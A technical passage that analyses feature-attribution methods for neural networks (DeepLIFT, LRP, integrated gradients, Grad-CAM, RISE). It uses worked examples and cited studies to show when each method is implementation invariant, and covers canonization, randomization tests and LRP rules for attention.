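The two explanations nearly agree when the output is large, but when it is barely above zero, x₂'s score is eleven times as large in g as in f.

### Why the chain rule fails for ratios

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite differences. That is correct, but the formula they give for it does not show the problem. It describes a single chain, in which a quantity u determines v and v determines w. There the rule does hold for finite changes, because

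Δw/Δu = (Δw/Δv) · (Δv/Δu)

whenever the denominators are not zero. The Δv simply cancels.

DeepLIFT runs into a problem when a unit adds up several inputs. In f, the sum entering the output unit rises from −1 to 1 because x₁ and x₂ both change. The first half of that rise has no effect on the output. DeepLIFT averages over the whole rise to get a ratio of 1/2, which it applies to both features. In g, the 1 is subtracted in x₁'s own hidden unit instead. The first third of that unit's rise has no effect, so DeepLIFT reduces x₁'s attribution by a third and leaves x₂'s unchanged.

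Derivatives avoid this because they are all evaluated at the same point. At (3, 1), every active ReLU has slope 1, regardless of where the network subtracts its constant. A ratio of finite differences also depends on the values at the baseline, where f and g both output 0 but compute it from different sums.

The counterexample needs two features. If a network has only one, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the whole change in output, which is the same for any equivalent network.

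### One backward pass with different factors

Ancona and colleagues put these methods into a common form. Suppose each unit computes a weighted sum z and then applies a nonlinear function σ. Backpropagation follows every route from the output back to a feature, multiplies the weights and the slopes σ′(z) along each route, and adds up the routes. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the main rule of LRP do exactly this with another factor in place of the slope:

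| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | σ′(z) | xᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | σ′(z), with the result averaged along the line | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |
| LRP, epsilon rule | σ(z) / z | xᵢ |

Here z′ is the sum entering the unit at the baseline. In a standard machine-learning library, a few lines of code can switch between the methods by overriding the derivative of the nonlinear function. Guided backpropagation does not fit the table because its factor also depends on the sign of the backpropagated signal.

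DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs one for every point on the line. Ancona and colleagues compared the two methods' scores on image and text classifiers and found a very high correlation in most cases, so they regard DeepLIFT as a good, faster approximation of integrated gradients. The result at (11, 1) is consistent with their finding, but the finding doesn't guarantee a good approximation at inputs like (2.1, 1).

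The approximation failed on a text model that multiplies activations together. Ancona and colleagues give ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) as a small example. At (3, 1) the output is 2. If the multiplication keeps its ordinary derivative, DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 2, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to the output of 2.

### LRP depends on what happens to the constant

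Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP. It starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the input. Under the epsilon rule, unit j passes to unit i the share

zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)),

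where zᵢⱼ is unit i's activation times the weight that connects it to j, and zⱼ is the total. The small number ε prevents division by values close to zero.

A unit's sum usually includes a constant, called a bias, as well as the contributions of other units. f has a bias of −1 on its output unit, and g has the same bias on x₁'s hidden unit. Whether LRP treats f and g alike depends on whether zⱼ includes the bias.

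Ancona and colleagues include the bias in each unit's total, following an equation in the 2015 paper. In f, the output unit's total is then 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. With ε small enough to ignore, x₁'s hidden unit receives 3/1 = 3, x₂'s receives −1, and the bias receives −1. The hidden units pass their relevance straight to the features, so the scores are (3, −1). In g, the output unit passes 2 to x₁'s hidden unit and −1 to x₂'s. The total for x₁'s hidden unit is 3 − 1 = 2, so it passes 3/2 × 2 = 3 to x₁ and −1 to the bias, and the scores are again (3, −1).

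Gradient times input gives the same scores, and Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods always agree on networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. They agree because σ(z)/z for a ReLU equals its derivative, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative (see the table of factors). In this form, the epsilon rule is therefore implementation invariant on ReLU networks.

The 2017 figure from Sundararajan and colleagues instead lists LRP scores of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. For LRP they cite *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), where the total includes only the incoming units, not the bias. That formula reproduces the published scores exactly. The output unit of f has a total of 3 − 1 = 2, so x₁ receives 3/2 and x₂ receives −1/2. In g the output unit again sends 2 and −1,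 and x₁'s hidden unit passes all of its relevance to x₁.

The counterexample therefore works against only one of the two versions of the epsilon rule. Later work often ignores this distinction. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites the 2017 paper as showing that LRP in general is not invariant, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) cites it for the same claim about LRP on ReLU layers.

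Even with the bias included, the scores for f and g match exactly only when ε is negligible. With ε = 1, the scores become (1.125, −0.25) for f and (1, −0.25) for g. An ε of 1 is realistic, since it gave the best heatmaps of the values that Binder and colleagues tried on two large image datasets, but it has less effect in a network whose sums are much larger than 1. LRP also has rules that pass on only positive contributions, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows that one of these is not invariant either.

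The full set of scores at (3, 1) is:

| Method | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| LRP epsilon rule, bias included, negligible ε | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP epsilon rule, bias left out, negligible ε | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

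All of these methods read the network's internals, and for most of them f and g make no difference.

### An invariant score can still be wrong

At x = 2, where 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat, the gradient and gradient times input both assign 0 to x, the only feature. This is wrong, and it happens for every network that computes the function. The epsilon rule with the bias included equals gradient times input, so it also assigns 0 to x, and here all the relevance goes to the output unit's bias.

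Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give the correct score of 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is 1/2, and 2 × 1/2 = 1. DeepLIFT gets the same 1/2 from a single ratio. Of the methods in the table, only integrated gradients is both sensitive and invariant. The gradient is invariant but not sensitive, DeepLIFT is sensitive but not invariant, and guided backpropagation is neither.

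### Path methods

Integrated gradients uses a straight line, but other routes from baseline to input are possible. A path method chooses a route γ(t) and gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

At each small step along the route, a feature earns its current gradient times the distance it moves. When only one feature moves, it earns the whole change in output. Three routes from (0, 0) to (3, 1) give:

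| Route | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| x₁ moves first, then x₂ | 2 | −1 |
| x₂ moves first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

DeepLIFT's answer on f matches the straight-line path, and its answer on g matches the path where x₁ moves first. Either would divide the credit reasonably. The problem is that the position of a constant inside the network determines which one the user gets.

Sundararajan and colleagues stated a theorem about these methods, which they took from a 2004 paper by the economist Eric Friedman. It says that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy four conditions:

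- **Implementation invariance.** Equivalent networks get the same scores.
- **Sensitivity (b).** A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero. RISE fails this test.
- **Linearity.** If a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Occlusion and gradient times input both fail this on F.

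If the theorem held, anyone who wanted these four properties would only have to choose a route. It needs several corrections.

### Corrections to the theorem

The first correction, already in the 2017 paper, is that averages of path methods also satisfy the four conditions, so "path methods" has to include averages over several routes. Shapley values are an example, because they average over all the routes in which features move one at a time. For F, these are the last two routes in the table.

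*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* showed that the theorem is false even under that reading. Friedman studied how to share the cost of a joint project, where more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output, however, can fall as a feature rises, and its features can have negative scores. Friedman's proof covers only routes on which no feature backtracks, and only the restrictions on costs exclude the other routes.

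Without those restrictions, backtracking routes meet all four conditions but can give strange results. Take the product x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Suppose the route first goes around the edge of the square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then takes the straight line to (1, 1). The loop gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 1, and the straight line adds 1/2 to each, so the final scores are −0.5 and 1.5. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output in the square. An average of routes without backtracking can't give such an input a negative score.

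The 2022 paper repairs the theorem by adding a condition, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. At least for smooth functions, a method satisfies this condition along with linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b) exactly when it is an average over routes without backtracking. The proof extends to ReLU networks when the scores exist and the routes don't run along kinks. Implementation invariance need not be a separate condition, because it follows from the paper's definition of an attribution method. The paper leaves open whether the original four-condition version would hold if the averages could include backtracking routes.

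The 2017 paper also derived completeness from conditions that were too weak, requiring only that the function be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. It climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under two stronger conditions. The output must change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and the gradient must exist at almost every point on the route from baseline to input. Common deep networks meet the first condition. The second can fail, for instance when max(x₁, x₂) has baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because the function has no gradient anywhere on the straight line between them.

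### Why a straight line

In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is special because integrated gradients, which follows it, is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values at the input and at the baseline.

Lerma and Lucas found that a method can preserve symmetry without always using a straight line, because the symmetry condition applies only when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value. The method can use a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lerma and Lucas call this counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it.

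Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the loophole with a condition called affine scale invariance, which requires a feature's score to stay the same when its units change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Among methods that use a single route without backtracking, only integrated gradients satisfies both this condition and symmetry.

Shapley values satisfy both conditions too, but they average over many routes, so they fall outside that result. The two methods disagree on min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller along the entire line. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, wrote that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

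## Rewriting an image classifier without changing its output

With the bias included, LRP's epsilon rule gives f and g the same scores because it passes on negative contributions as well as positive ones. Many LRP heatmaps of photographs come from a different rule, the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions. Each unit j divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions:

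Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [aₖwₖⱼ]⁺ ) · Rⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and [u]⁺ equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. If three units contribute 6, 2 and −5 to a sum, they receive 3/4, 1/4 and none of its relevance. According to *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020), two other explanation methods, deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop, use the same rule.

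Versions of the rule differ in how they treat the bias, as versions of the epsilon rule do. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adds a positive bias to the denominator, so the bias absorbs part of the relevance. The worked cases below leave out the bias unless noted.

### Two units that cancel

The simplest network that computes y = x₁ gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and the z+ rule assigns all of it to x₁, so the scores are (1, 0).

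Now insert a layer of three hidden units without ReLUs. The first copies x₁, and the other two both copy x₂. The output is

y = h₁ + 10h₂ − 10h₃ = x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₂,

which is still x₁ for every input. The contributions to the output are now 1, 10 and −10. The z+ rule ignores the −10 and divides the relevance in the ratio 1 to 10, so x₁ scores 1/11 and x₂ scores 10/11.

| Method | Original network | Rewritten network |
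|---|---|---|
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | (1/11, 10/11) |
| Epsilon rule, negligible ε | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| RISE, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |

The epsilon rule sends 10 to one copy of x₂ and −10 to the other, and the two cancel when they reach x₂. If the weights are c and −c instead, the z+ rule gives x₂ a score of c/(1 + c), so whoever writes the network can choose almost any split. This is worse than DeepLIFT's error on f and g, where both explanations divided the credit reasonably, because here x₂ gets most of the credit even though it has no effect on the output at any input.

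Some rewrites leave the z+ scores unchanged. Reordering hidden units changes nothing in the formula. If the weights into a hidden unit are doubled and the weights out of it are halved, its activation doubles, but each outgoing product aᵢwᵢⱼ stays the same, and so do the incoming shares. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) studies conditions under which a network's function determines its parameters up to these two operations. The z+ rule would be invariant among networks that meet such conditions, but a network with added units that cancel each other does not meet them.

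### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real photograph, so it is hard to tell when a heatmap is wrong. Rao, Böhle and Schiele avoid this problem in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* with a test called DiFull. They arrange four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and pass each one separately through the classifier's convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. Each cell then has its own copy of the final classification layers, with the weights from the other three cells set to zero. The score being explained can therefore depend on only one cell, so any credit given to the other three is a mistake.

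The photographs come from ImageNet, and the classifier had labeled each with at least 99 percent confidence. The top-left and bottom-right cells show different photographs of the same class, so a method that highlights everything resembling that class will fail. The test measures the fraction of positive attribution that falls in the connected cell. A heatmap spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25.

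The gradient-based methods and LRP got nearly perfect results on the unmodified networks. Occlusion also did well when Rao and colleagues applied it to the image, because covering a photograph that is disconnected from the output cannot change that output.

Grad-CAM did badly. It takes the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. It weights each map by the gradient of the class score with respect to the map's values, averaged over all positions. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero.

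Grad-CAM makes this error because it averages the gradients across each map. Suppose a four-cell map has an activation of 4 in each of the two cells that show photographs of the same class. The gradient is 0.8 in the connected cell and 0 in the other three, so the average is 0.2. Grad-CAM gives both photographs a score of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, although one of them has no influence on the output. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies activations and gradients position by position, avoids the error.

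Grad-CAM is not implementation invariant either. Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has two positions, which hold x₁ and x₂, and the network outputs their sum. An equivalent network could put x₁ + x₂ in the first position and 0 in the second. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the heatmap is (1, 1) for the first network and (2, 0) for the second.

RISE is a black-box method, so rewriting the classifier without changing its output can't affect it, but it still performed poorly. Its heatmaps were good for about half of the grids and noisy for the rest. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 random masks per explanation, fewer than RISE's inventors used, though they found similar results with 6,000 masks on a subset of experiments. They attribute the poor performance to the random masks, because a pixel in a disconnected cell gets credit whenever it happens to share a mask with useful pixels in the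 connected cell. Using more masks makes this credit less noisy but doesn't remove it, just as x₂ still gets credit in the toy case.

### Moving the heatmap to the wrong photographs

Rao and colleagues then rewrote VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, in the DiFull setup. They inserted a linear layer between the last feature maps and the first classification layer. Most of its units carry the original calculation forward unchanged. Two extra units each sum all the activations from the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. Both feed the next layer with the same weight, so they cancel and the classifier's output stays the same for every image.

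This rewrite is a larger version of the toy one and had the same result. The z+ rule passed relevance through the positive unit but not the negative one, so nearly all the relevance moved to the photographs that cannot affect the output. Rao and colleagues show this with heatmaps rather than a score.

Occlusion, RISE and the gradient give the same scores before and after the rewrite. Grad-CAM also gives the same scores when applied to the last feature maps, because the inserted layer comes after them and leaves their activations and gradients unchanged. Its heatmap still highlights the wrong copy of the class.

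Rao and colleagues conclude that someone could control which pixels get credit by supplying a suitable equivalent model. A company could do this to an auditor who relies on z+ heatmaps. The auditor would find nothing odd in the model's outputs, though anyone who looked through the weights could see the two extra units.

Switching to the epsilon rule would make it harder to locate the right photograph. In a companion test where all four cells can influence the score, Rao and colleagues varied a setting called γ, which gives additional weight to positive contributions. At γ = 0 the rule is the epsilon rule, and as γ grows it approaches z+. The rule located the right photograph poorly at values up to 0.01, particularly at the pixel level, but did well at larger values. The researchers suspect that z+ scores well because it carries the signs from the last layers down to the pixels, while ignoring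 some of what the network computes in between.

### Batch normalization

Nobody trains a classifier with two large cancelling units by accident. Batch normalization, by contrast, is in most modern image classifiers, and it creates the same kind of ambiguity. It keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, which speeds up training. For a unit's sum z, it computes

BN(z) = s · (z − μ) / √(v + ε) + t,

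where μ and v are the mean and variance of z, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and s and t are learned. During training, μ and v come from the current batch of examples. Afterwards they are constants, as *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out, so the whole operation is just multiplication by one fixed number and addition of another.

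After training, a batch normalization layer can merge into the linear layer before it, because its mean μ, variance v, scale s and shift t are fixed. If the linear layer computes z = w·x + b, the merged layer has weights w · s/√(v + ε) and bias (b − μ) · s/√(v + ε) + t, where ε is the small constant that batch normalization adds to the variance. The network then has one step in place of two, and its output is the same.

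For example, suppose a network computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ and then y = 2 − z. The second step is a batch normalization with μ = 0, s = −1, t = 2 and √(v + ε) = 1. At (1, 1), both z and y are 1.

LRP requires a rule for the second step of the two-step network. One simple choice is to treat that step as a mere adjustment and pass the relevance through unchanged. The unit z then has a relevance of 1, and its only positive contribution comes from x₁, so the scores are (1, 0).

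Merging the steps first gives y = 2 − 2x₁ + x₂. The only feature with a positive contribution is then x₂, so the scores are (0, 1). If the positive bias of 2 also receives a share, the scores are (0, 1/3).

The merged version gives the better explanation. Raising x₁ lowers y, and occlusion with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (−2, 1). The two-step calculation assigned all the relevance to x₁ because passing relevance straight through ignored the minus sign in the second step. Still, neither z+ explanation can show that x₁ lowers the output.

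### Canonization

Defenders of LRP respond by rewriting every network into a standard form before explaining it, a step they call canonization. If two equivalent networks end up in the same form, any method will then give them the same explanation, even if the method itself is not invariant.

The most detailed study is *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022). Three of its authors, Binder, Samek and Lapuschkin, helped invent LRP, and Lapuschkin was the first author of the 2015 LRP paper, under the name Bach. The study accepts that LRP violates implementation invariance and treats batch normalization as an important cause.

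In VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet classifiers, batch normalization directly follows a linear layer, and the merging formula applies. DenseNet is harder because each block receives the outputs of many earlier blocks. Batch normalization comes first in a block, then a ReLU, then a convolution, so there is a ReLU in the way of the merge. Pahde and colleagues swap the first two steps by changing the ReLU's threshold. For example,

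ReLU(3x − 6) = 3 · max(x, 2) − 6.

The right-hand side applies the new threshold before the scaling, so the scaling can be merged into the convolution. If the scale is negative, the new function has to keep values below the threshold instead of above it. The formula printed in the paper is wrong in this case because it puts the cut-off at minus the threshold. For ReLU(2 − x) at x = 1, it returns 0 instead of 1.

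Pahde and colleagues compared explanations with and without canonization on 50 ImageNet classes. The results for Excitation Backprop, which is the z+ rule, were:

| Network | Faithfulness | Relevance inside the object's box | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
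| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.89 |

Faithfulness measures how far the class score falls as blurred patches replace the regions with the highest relevance, so higher is better. The last column compares the heatmaps for the correct class and a random other class, and lower is better.

The gain was large for DenseNet and close to zero for ResNet-18. For EfficientNet, the share of relevance inside the object's box fell, and faithfulness dropped from 0.29 to 0.20 with another LRP setting that gives negative contributions half the weight of positive ones. Canonization also had mixed effects on the heatmaps for a model that answers questions about images. On complex questions, one measure of how well the heatmap highlighted the relevant objects rose from 0.54 to 0.63 with a custom LRP setting but fell from 0.66 to 0.62 with Excitation Backprop.

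All of this concerns whether the standard form produces better heatmaps, not whether equivalent networks always reach the same standard form.

### Which rewrites canonization can undo

Merging batch normalization undoes one kind of rewrite. A canonizer that merged every pair of adjacent linear layers would also undo the VGG19 trick, since x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₂ collapses to x₁. But a few ReLUs are enough to defeat it. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the identity

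ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x) − ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−2x) = −1,

which holds for every x. Apply it to x₂, add 1 to both sides, multiply by 10, and add the result, which is always zero, to y = x₁. (The value x₁ can pass through the same layer as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁).) At (1, 1), the positive contributions from hidden units are 1 from x₁ and 10 from ReLU(2x₂ − 1), so the z+ scores are again (1/11, 10/11). No two adjacent linear layers are left to merge, and no unit duplicates another.

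A canonizer could learn to recognise this identity as well, but equivalent networks can also differ in depth. Zhang and Bölcskei use this pair:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both networks return 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. The first has two hidden layers and the second has one, so no series of changes, each made within a single layer, can turn one into the other. At x = 0.5, both return 0.5. If the z+ rule includes positive biases, it gives x a score of 0 in the first network, because the only positive contribution to the last ReLU is the bias of 1. In the second network, it gives x a score of 0.5.

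Zhang and Bölcskei found a complete set of rewrites for ReLU networks. They translate each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of this logic can turn one formula into the other in finitely many steps. This holds for networks that meet a mild technical condition, and the axioms must be extended for networks whose weights are not all integers. The result does not provide a quick way to bring all equivalent networks into one form.

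There is probably no fast canonizer for all ReLU networks, meaning a procedure that rewrites any two networks that compute the same function into the same form. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is coNP-complete once they have two or more hidden layers. A fast canonizer would make this decision fast too, because one could canonize both networks and compare the results. It can therefore exist only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. For networks with one hidden layer, there is an efficient test for equivalence. The result is about the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out a fast canonizer that handles most trained networks.

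Canonization as practised thus restores invariance only for selected rewrites. This helps stop ordinary design choices, such as where to put batch normalization, from affecting the explanation, but it offers little protection against someone who picks a rewrite the canonizer doesn't handle. Attention blocks need separate treatment because *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* traces a further failure to the order of multiplication.

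Pahde and colleagues left guided backpropagation out of their experiment because canonization does not affect it, and they group it with the implementation-invariant methods. Merging two linear steps does leave its scores unchanged, but rewriting −x as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) changes them.

### When the model changes and the heatmap does not

In the last column of Pahde and colleagues' table, a similarity of 1.00 between classes means that the z+ heatmap for the correct class is practically the same as the one for a randomly chosen class. The explanation stays the same even though the function being explained changes, which is the reverse of the problem in the rewrites so far.

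Researchers usually test for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and checking whether the heatmap changes, as Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists several versions of the test, which randomize the whole network, a single layer, or one layer after another from either end. Adebayo and colleagues also proposed retraining the model on shuffled labels. Sarpong and Commey regard both checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

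Sixt and colleagues ran the weight test, from the last layer to the first, on a wide range of methods that modify backpropagation, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and 200 images. For many of the methods, the heatmap stayed nearly the same even after several layers had random weights. In one VGG-16 example, they used the z+ rule to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. After scaling, the difference between the two heatmaps had an L1 norm (the sum of the absolute differences) of 0.000371.

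The cause is the same feature that let the cancelling units fool the rule. Because z+ ignores negative contributions, each layer only ever passes on non-negative shares of relevance, and repeated mixing of non-negative shares evens out differences. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit sends 60 percent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 percent to the other. The table shows what arrives if all the relevance starts at the first unit or at the second:

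| Layers passed | Start at first unit | Start at second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |
| 5 | (0.5002, 0.4998) | (0.4998, 0.5002) |

The later layers determine where the relevance starts, but after five steps the starting point hardly affects the result. In real networks the shares vary with the weights and activations, but Sixt and colleagues proved that products of such non-negative matrices still approach a rank-1 matrix under fairly general conditions. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. Heatmap software normally rescales its output, so differences in the multiple don't show either.

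The experiment started from two random relevance vectors at a late layer and followed both back to the input to measure how quickly they converged. On a network with only six layers, the median cosine similarity of the two results under the z+ rule was above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction. All the tested methods except DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule reached at least 0.99, although one LRP setting with large negative weights converged less strongly on VGG-16.

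The epsilon rule avoids convergence because on these networks it equals gradient times input, and gradients include both positive and negative values. DeepLIFT avoids it because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance flow into each other. When Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by propagating positive and negative relevance separately, DeepLIFT converged like the others. DeepLIFT therefore responds to the whole network, as the gradient does, but unlike the gradient it violates implementation invariance. The z+ rule also violates implementation invariance and does not respond to the whole network.

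One inserted layer near the top of VGG19 could move the whole heatmap, even though later layers are supposed to make little difference, because the DiFull cells never mix in the convolutional layers. The top layers can still determine which cell receives the relevance, but the pattern inside a cell is largely fixed. Sixt and colleagues saw something similar in a popular LRP recipe that uses the epsilon rule for the last few layers and, for the rest, a rule that favours positive contributions. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed how bright different areas of the heatmap were, but not the details within them.

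They also suggest that so few people had noticed because most benchmark photographs show a single object, so a heatmap that ignores the class still lands on roughly the right place. People may also have missed the problem because, without a known correct explanation, they can easily blame the network for an odd one.

### Objections to randomization tests

Defenders of LRP have criticised the weight test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from conflicting evidence. Guided backpropagation and LRP score poorly when researchers randomize the network from the top. But when researchers blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants identified influential regions better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients did.

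One of their objections is that the weight test favors noisy heatmaps. The test usually uses the structural similarity index to compare heatmaps from before and after randomization, and this index depends on how the two maps vary together. A method that produces random dots gets an excellent score because its two maps are unrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are quite noisy, which improves their scores.

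The other objections concern how much a correct heatmap should change when layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, even a randomized one, so the heatmap score for that surface should stay near zero. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer. Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34 classifier and found that the new class scores still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar.

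Large activations also tend to remain influential. If two groups have the same number of units, and every activation in the first is at least ten times as large as any in the second, random weights have at most about a 3 percent chance of giving the second group the larger positive total, by Binder and colleagues' theorem.

They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but that researchers should not use it to rank methods that do. They also report earlier findings that the test's results depend on the task and on details of preparation. For instance, integrated gradients failed one version of the test when the researchers discarded the signs of its scores, but passed when they kept the signs.

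These are good reasons to distrust a ranking by structural similarity. They are a much weaker defense of the z+ rule, because Sixt and colleagues' proof doesn't involve random weights or a similarity index. In the cat and spaniel example, the network was fully trained and only the class being explained changed. Binder and colleagues' arguments explain why the two heatmaps might share some blank areas, but not why they are nearly identical.

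Whether heatmaps appear to change can depend on the similarity measure. A newer paper, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomized the last three layers of VGG16 and tested an LRP variant called SplitLRP. The rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps was about 1.00, which suggests no change, but their structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

*Playing the Network Backward* examines LRP's internal calculation separately from the heatmap it produces. The paper treats LRP as a set of random routes from the output back to the input, and measures how much the routes' probabilities change when the weights are randomized. The change was large as soon as the last layer was randomized, and soon came close to the level for entirely random networks. Yet on a vision transformer with all its layers randomized, LRP heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the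 highest of any method in the comparison. LRP's internal calculation responded to the later layers, but adding up the routes into one score per pixel removed much of that response.

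## Changing the order of multiplication in attention

Batch normalization multiplies each activation by a number that stays fixed after training, so it can merge into the layer before it. Attention, the main operation in transformer models, multiplies activations by other activations. The LRP rules for linear layers apply only when one factor in each product is a fixed weight, so LRP needs another rule to divide relevance between two factors that both depend on the input.

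### Queries, keys and values

A transformer represents each token as a list of activations. An attention layer multiplies this list by three tables of learned weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares its query with every token's key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives each token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the average of the values under these weights. If Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all tokens, then

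A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV,

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, and d is the length of a key.

For example, scores of 1.39 and 0 produce attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the two tokens have values 5 and 10, the output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.

### Two rules for a product

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants. The output is then a linear function of the values, so the epsilon rule applies. In the example, the values receive relevances of 4 and 2. The attention weights receive no relevance, and neither do the queries and keys that produced them.

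Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this leaves part of the model unexplained. A word in a question may matter mainly because it directs attention to the right sentence, and CP-LRP assigns it no relevance for that. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. In the example, the values receive 2 and 1, and so do the attention weights.

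Shapley values justify the halving. With a baseline of zero, a product of two factors stays at zero until both are present, so the factor added second gets all the credit. Each factor is added second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit on average.

AttnLRP then passes the relevance of the attention weights back through softmax. If token i has score zᵢ and attention weight Aᵢ, and its attention weight has relevance Rᵢ, the score receives

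zᵢ · (Rᵢ − Aᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ).

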